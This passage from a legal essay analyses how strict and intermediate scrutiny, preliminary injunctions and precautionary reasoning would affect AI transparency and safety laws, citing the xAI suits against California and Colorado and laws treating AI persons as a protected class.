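Disclosure laws have produced more rulings. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when the government orders someone to say something in particular.
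- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising.
- A lenient test applies to required commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on, but he applied intermediate scrutiny and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI's appeal was still pending in June.

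Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that transparency laws are "not doomed", but that legislators can no longer count on a lenient test. The federal appeals court for California has blocked a law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. It has also rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. Both rulings could make it harder to defend laws that require AI developers to describe catastrophic risks, since scientists disagree about those risks too. The state's best reply is that the same court suggested a legislature may require companies to disclose their existing policies.

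Laws that restrict content have done worse. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material after finding that it probably failed strict scrutiny.

xAI's suit against Colorado ended without an answer to this question. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued in April 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and instructions to fit the state's views on fairness and race. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that the complaint also claimed the law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection.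 The Justice Department moved to join the challenge two weeks after xAI sued.

A magistrate judge then paused enforcement because both sides had asked him to, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports. He did not rule on whether xAI was right. Legislators were already trying to amend the law before their session ended on 13 May, according to The Denver Gazette, and they repealed it before it took effect. PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit*, whose title overstates the agreed pause, describes the replacement as a disclosure-only law due to start on 1 January 2027.

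None of these rulings concerns a law against catastrophic harm. They show only that judges have been more willing to tolerate rules about disclosing facts than rules about what an AI system may say. They may also make AI safety laws look more likely to survive than they would be if AI were a protected class. In a speech case, a state can often persuade the judge to use a weaker test by showing that the speech is commercial, but it would not have that option if its law named a protected class.

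### Losing before the final ruling

Colorado's law never took effect, although no court found it invalid. The constitutional challenge was probably not the only reason, since the law already had many critics in the legislature. But the case illustrates how such a challenge can affect a law long before a final judgment.

Heightened scrutiny could disable precautionary regulation mainly through preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. Heightened scrutiny makes it much easier to show a probable win, because the government has to justify the law at trial, and in *Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita* (2006) the Supreme Court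 held that it has the same burden at the preliminary stage. The state would therefore need its evidence ready as soon as an AI person sued, while the challenger might need little more than the text of the law.

Irreparable harm would also be easy to show. In *Tandon*, the Supreme Court repeated that losing religious freedom "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable, and courts often treat the loss of other constitutional rights the same way.

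The state would have its best chance on the balance of hardships. An AI person who is wrongly suspended loses some months and can then resume with its memory intact, but nobody can undo the result if a judge wrongly blocks the suspension of a system that can design a virus. This argument would be strong for a particular system with a proven dangerous ability and weak for a bookkeeping system. A judge who had already decided that the state would probably lose might not give it much weight.

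An injunction might not protect every AI person. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not part of the case. If one AI person won, the state could keep enforcing the law against the rest. But plaintiffs can still sue as a class, and 10,000 copies of the same model under the same law would be unusually well suited to a class action.

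Litigation under heightened scrutiny can also delay a law for years. In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors unless they took steps to keep minors out. A court blocked the act before it took effect. When the Supreme Court reviewed the injunction in 2004, in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the factual record was more than five years old and, the Court said, no longer reflected the technology. The justices kept the injunction in place and sent the case back for trial. The government lost at trial too, and when the litigation ended in 2009, the act had never been enforced.

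The same thing would happen faster with AI. Suppose a state tests five models, finds two of them dangerous and passes a law that restricts both. A judge blocks the law, and the trial takes place three years later. By then hardly anyone uses the two models and their successors have different faults, so the state's evidence is out of date. The challenger would correctly argue that the law no longer fits the danger. The state would have to repeat its tests throughout the case, at considerable expense, to have any chance of winning.

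Some legislatures would respond by not passing such laws, or by repealing them early. A state that loses a civil rights case usually has to pay the winner's attorney's fees. But in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who have won only a preliminary injunction can't collect those fees if the state then repeals the law, ending the case. A state whose AI law had been blocked would therefore save money by repealing it before trial, even if it thought the law was constitutional. States would abandon some defensible precautions without a final ruling on whether they were constitutional.

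### Protection against panic

Heightened scrutiny would also make some laws better at preventing harm, because a legislature that expects a judge to examine its reasons has to collect evidence and compare alternatives before it acts.

The pandemic cases show how this can work. California banned singing in church while, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out, its film industry appeared to have won an exemption. The state's expert explained that studios tested their workers as often as three times a week, which he thought would be impractical for a congregation. Gorsuch replied that California could at least have offered churches the option of testing. Without the lawsuit, the state might never have had to explain the exemption or consider whether the studios' precautions might work in churches. A similar suit by AI persons might reveal that a state had exempted its largest employer's systems from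 a safety rule. If those systems were as dangerous as the others, ending the exemption would make the public safer.

Heightened scrutiny is also supposed to protect people from laws passed out of fear. Suppose one model shuts down a hospital's network and two patients die. Within days, the legislature bars all AI persons from hospitals, including those that watch for early signs of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. If those systems save three patients a month, the ban will lead to more deaths than the accident within a month. A judge who asked which models had failed might keep the sepsis monitors working. San Francisco's plague quarantine of 1900 was a real precaution, adopted out of fear, that could have spread the disease.

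It is less clear how much protection judges provide, because they can be frightened too. In *Korematsu* the Supreme Court said that racial restrictions deserve "the most rigid scrutiny" but upheld the removal of Japanese Americans. The demanding test did not help much when the judges were unwilling to apply it. The pandemic cases suggest that the present Court is more willing to apply such a test, at least in religion cases.

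### Two precautions that conflict

Adrian Vermeule's *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law* (2012) argues that the precautionary reasoning usually associated with environmental and safety rules also appears throughout constitutional law, where the feared danger is the government itself. In 1785, for example, James Madison advised citizens to "take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties" rather than wait for proof that a small abuse would lead to a large one.

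Strict scrutiny is a precaution, as an AI safety law is. Under strict scrutiny, a court presumes that a law singling out a protected class is invalid before anyone has proved that legislators acted from prejudice. Legislators who pass an AI safety law presume that a system is dangerous before it has hurt anyone. A court reviewing such a law can't resolve its doubts in favor of both presumptions.

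Vermeule mainly objects that constitutional precautions often ignore the risks they create. A rule that weakens the government to prevent oppression may leave it unable to prevent other harms, including oppression by private parties. The rule may even cause the oppression it was meant to prevent, if officials who can't act lawfully in an emergency start to ignore the law. Vermeule would have constitutional decision-makers consider the risks on every side without favouring any in advance. Applied to AI persons, this would mean asking how much harm might come from wrongly blocking a safety law, as well as from wrongly upholding one.

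Defenders of strict scrutiny can reasonably reply that open-ended weighing is what went wrong in *Korematsu*. The government knows more than the judge about the danger and has reason to exaggerate it, so a judge who weighs that danger against the rights of an unpopular group will nearly always side with the government. A strict rule corrects for that bias, even though it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Vermeule is sceptical of such arguments. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), he and Eric Posner argued that fear does not reliably make governments act badly, and that judges should generally defer to them in emergencies.

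The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has for AI. Suppose that after a series of alarming incidents, states pass 20 laws restricting all AI persons, and only three are needed. Strict scrutiny stops 15 of the 17 unnecessary laws and one of the three necessary ones. That is a good result if the blocked necessary law would have prevented a local power cut, but a terrible one if it would have prevented a pandemic. A severe danger is a reason to worry more about wrongly blocking a law, but relying on severity alone leads back to the expected-harm arithmetic that could justify any restriction. The most sensible compromise is probably to keep the demanding test and let the state meet it with evidence about how the harm would occur.

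European courts would come closer to Vermeule's approach. Under proportionality review, a judge asks whether a law has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would do as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a European Union court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court said governments may act before a risk is fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Requiring a licence for every AI person would probably still fail, because a milder rule could spare the harmless ones. A temporary limit on a model with worrying test results would have a good chance of being upheld. Protected status would matter in Europe too, since the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons"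 for distinctions such as those based on sex.

### Precautions that remain open

Even if laws that single out AI faced strict scrutiny, a state could take many precautions by applying the same rules to humans and AI persons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that California could impose reasonable caps "across the board", and a legislature could similarly require a second approval for every remote change at a water plant, whoever makes it. Such a rule would normally get rational-basis review, so the legislature would not need to prove that anyone had poisoned a water supply. The drawback is that the rule would burden humans too, but this is also a safeguard, because voters are unlikely to accept a pointless burden on themselves.

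Lawmakers could also act early by restricting systems that do not yet exist, although developers might challenge this on free speech grounds. And they could require developers to test their models and report the results. If a state lacks the evidence to justify a restriction, a testing rule is usually the best first step, since it burdens AI persons very little and may produce the evidence the state needs.

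Short emergency measures would remain possible too. Suppose a hidden flaw lets a hostile message take over any system that uses a certain piece of software. A state could disconnect all of those systems for 14 days, whether they are AI persons or ordinary programs, and reconnect each one as soon as it passed a test. The order would be short enough for a court to tolerate. If the danger turned out to affect only one model, the state could use the two weeks of test results to defend a longer restriction on it.

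A permanent restriction on all AI persons, based on a danger that nobody has tested for, would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. It might survive intermediate scrutiny if the burden were light and lawmakers had substantial evidence for their prediction. The hardest case is a danger that no available test can detect. Lawmakers might have good theoretical reasons to fear it but no way to find out which systems pose it. Under strict scrutiny, they would probably have to either wait or restrict humans and AI persons alike.
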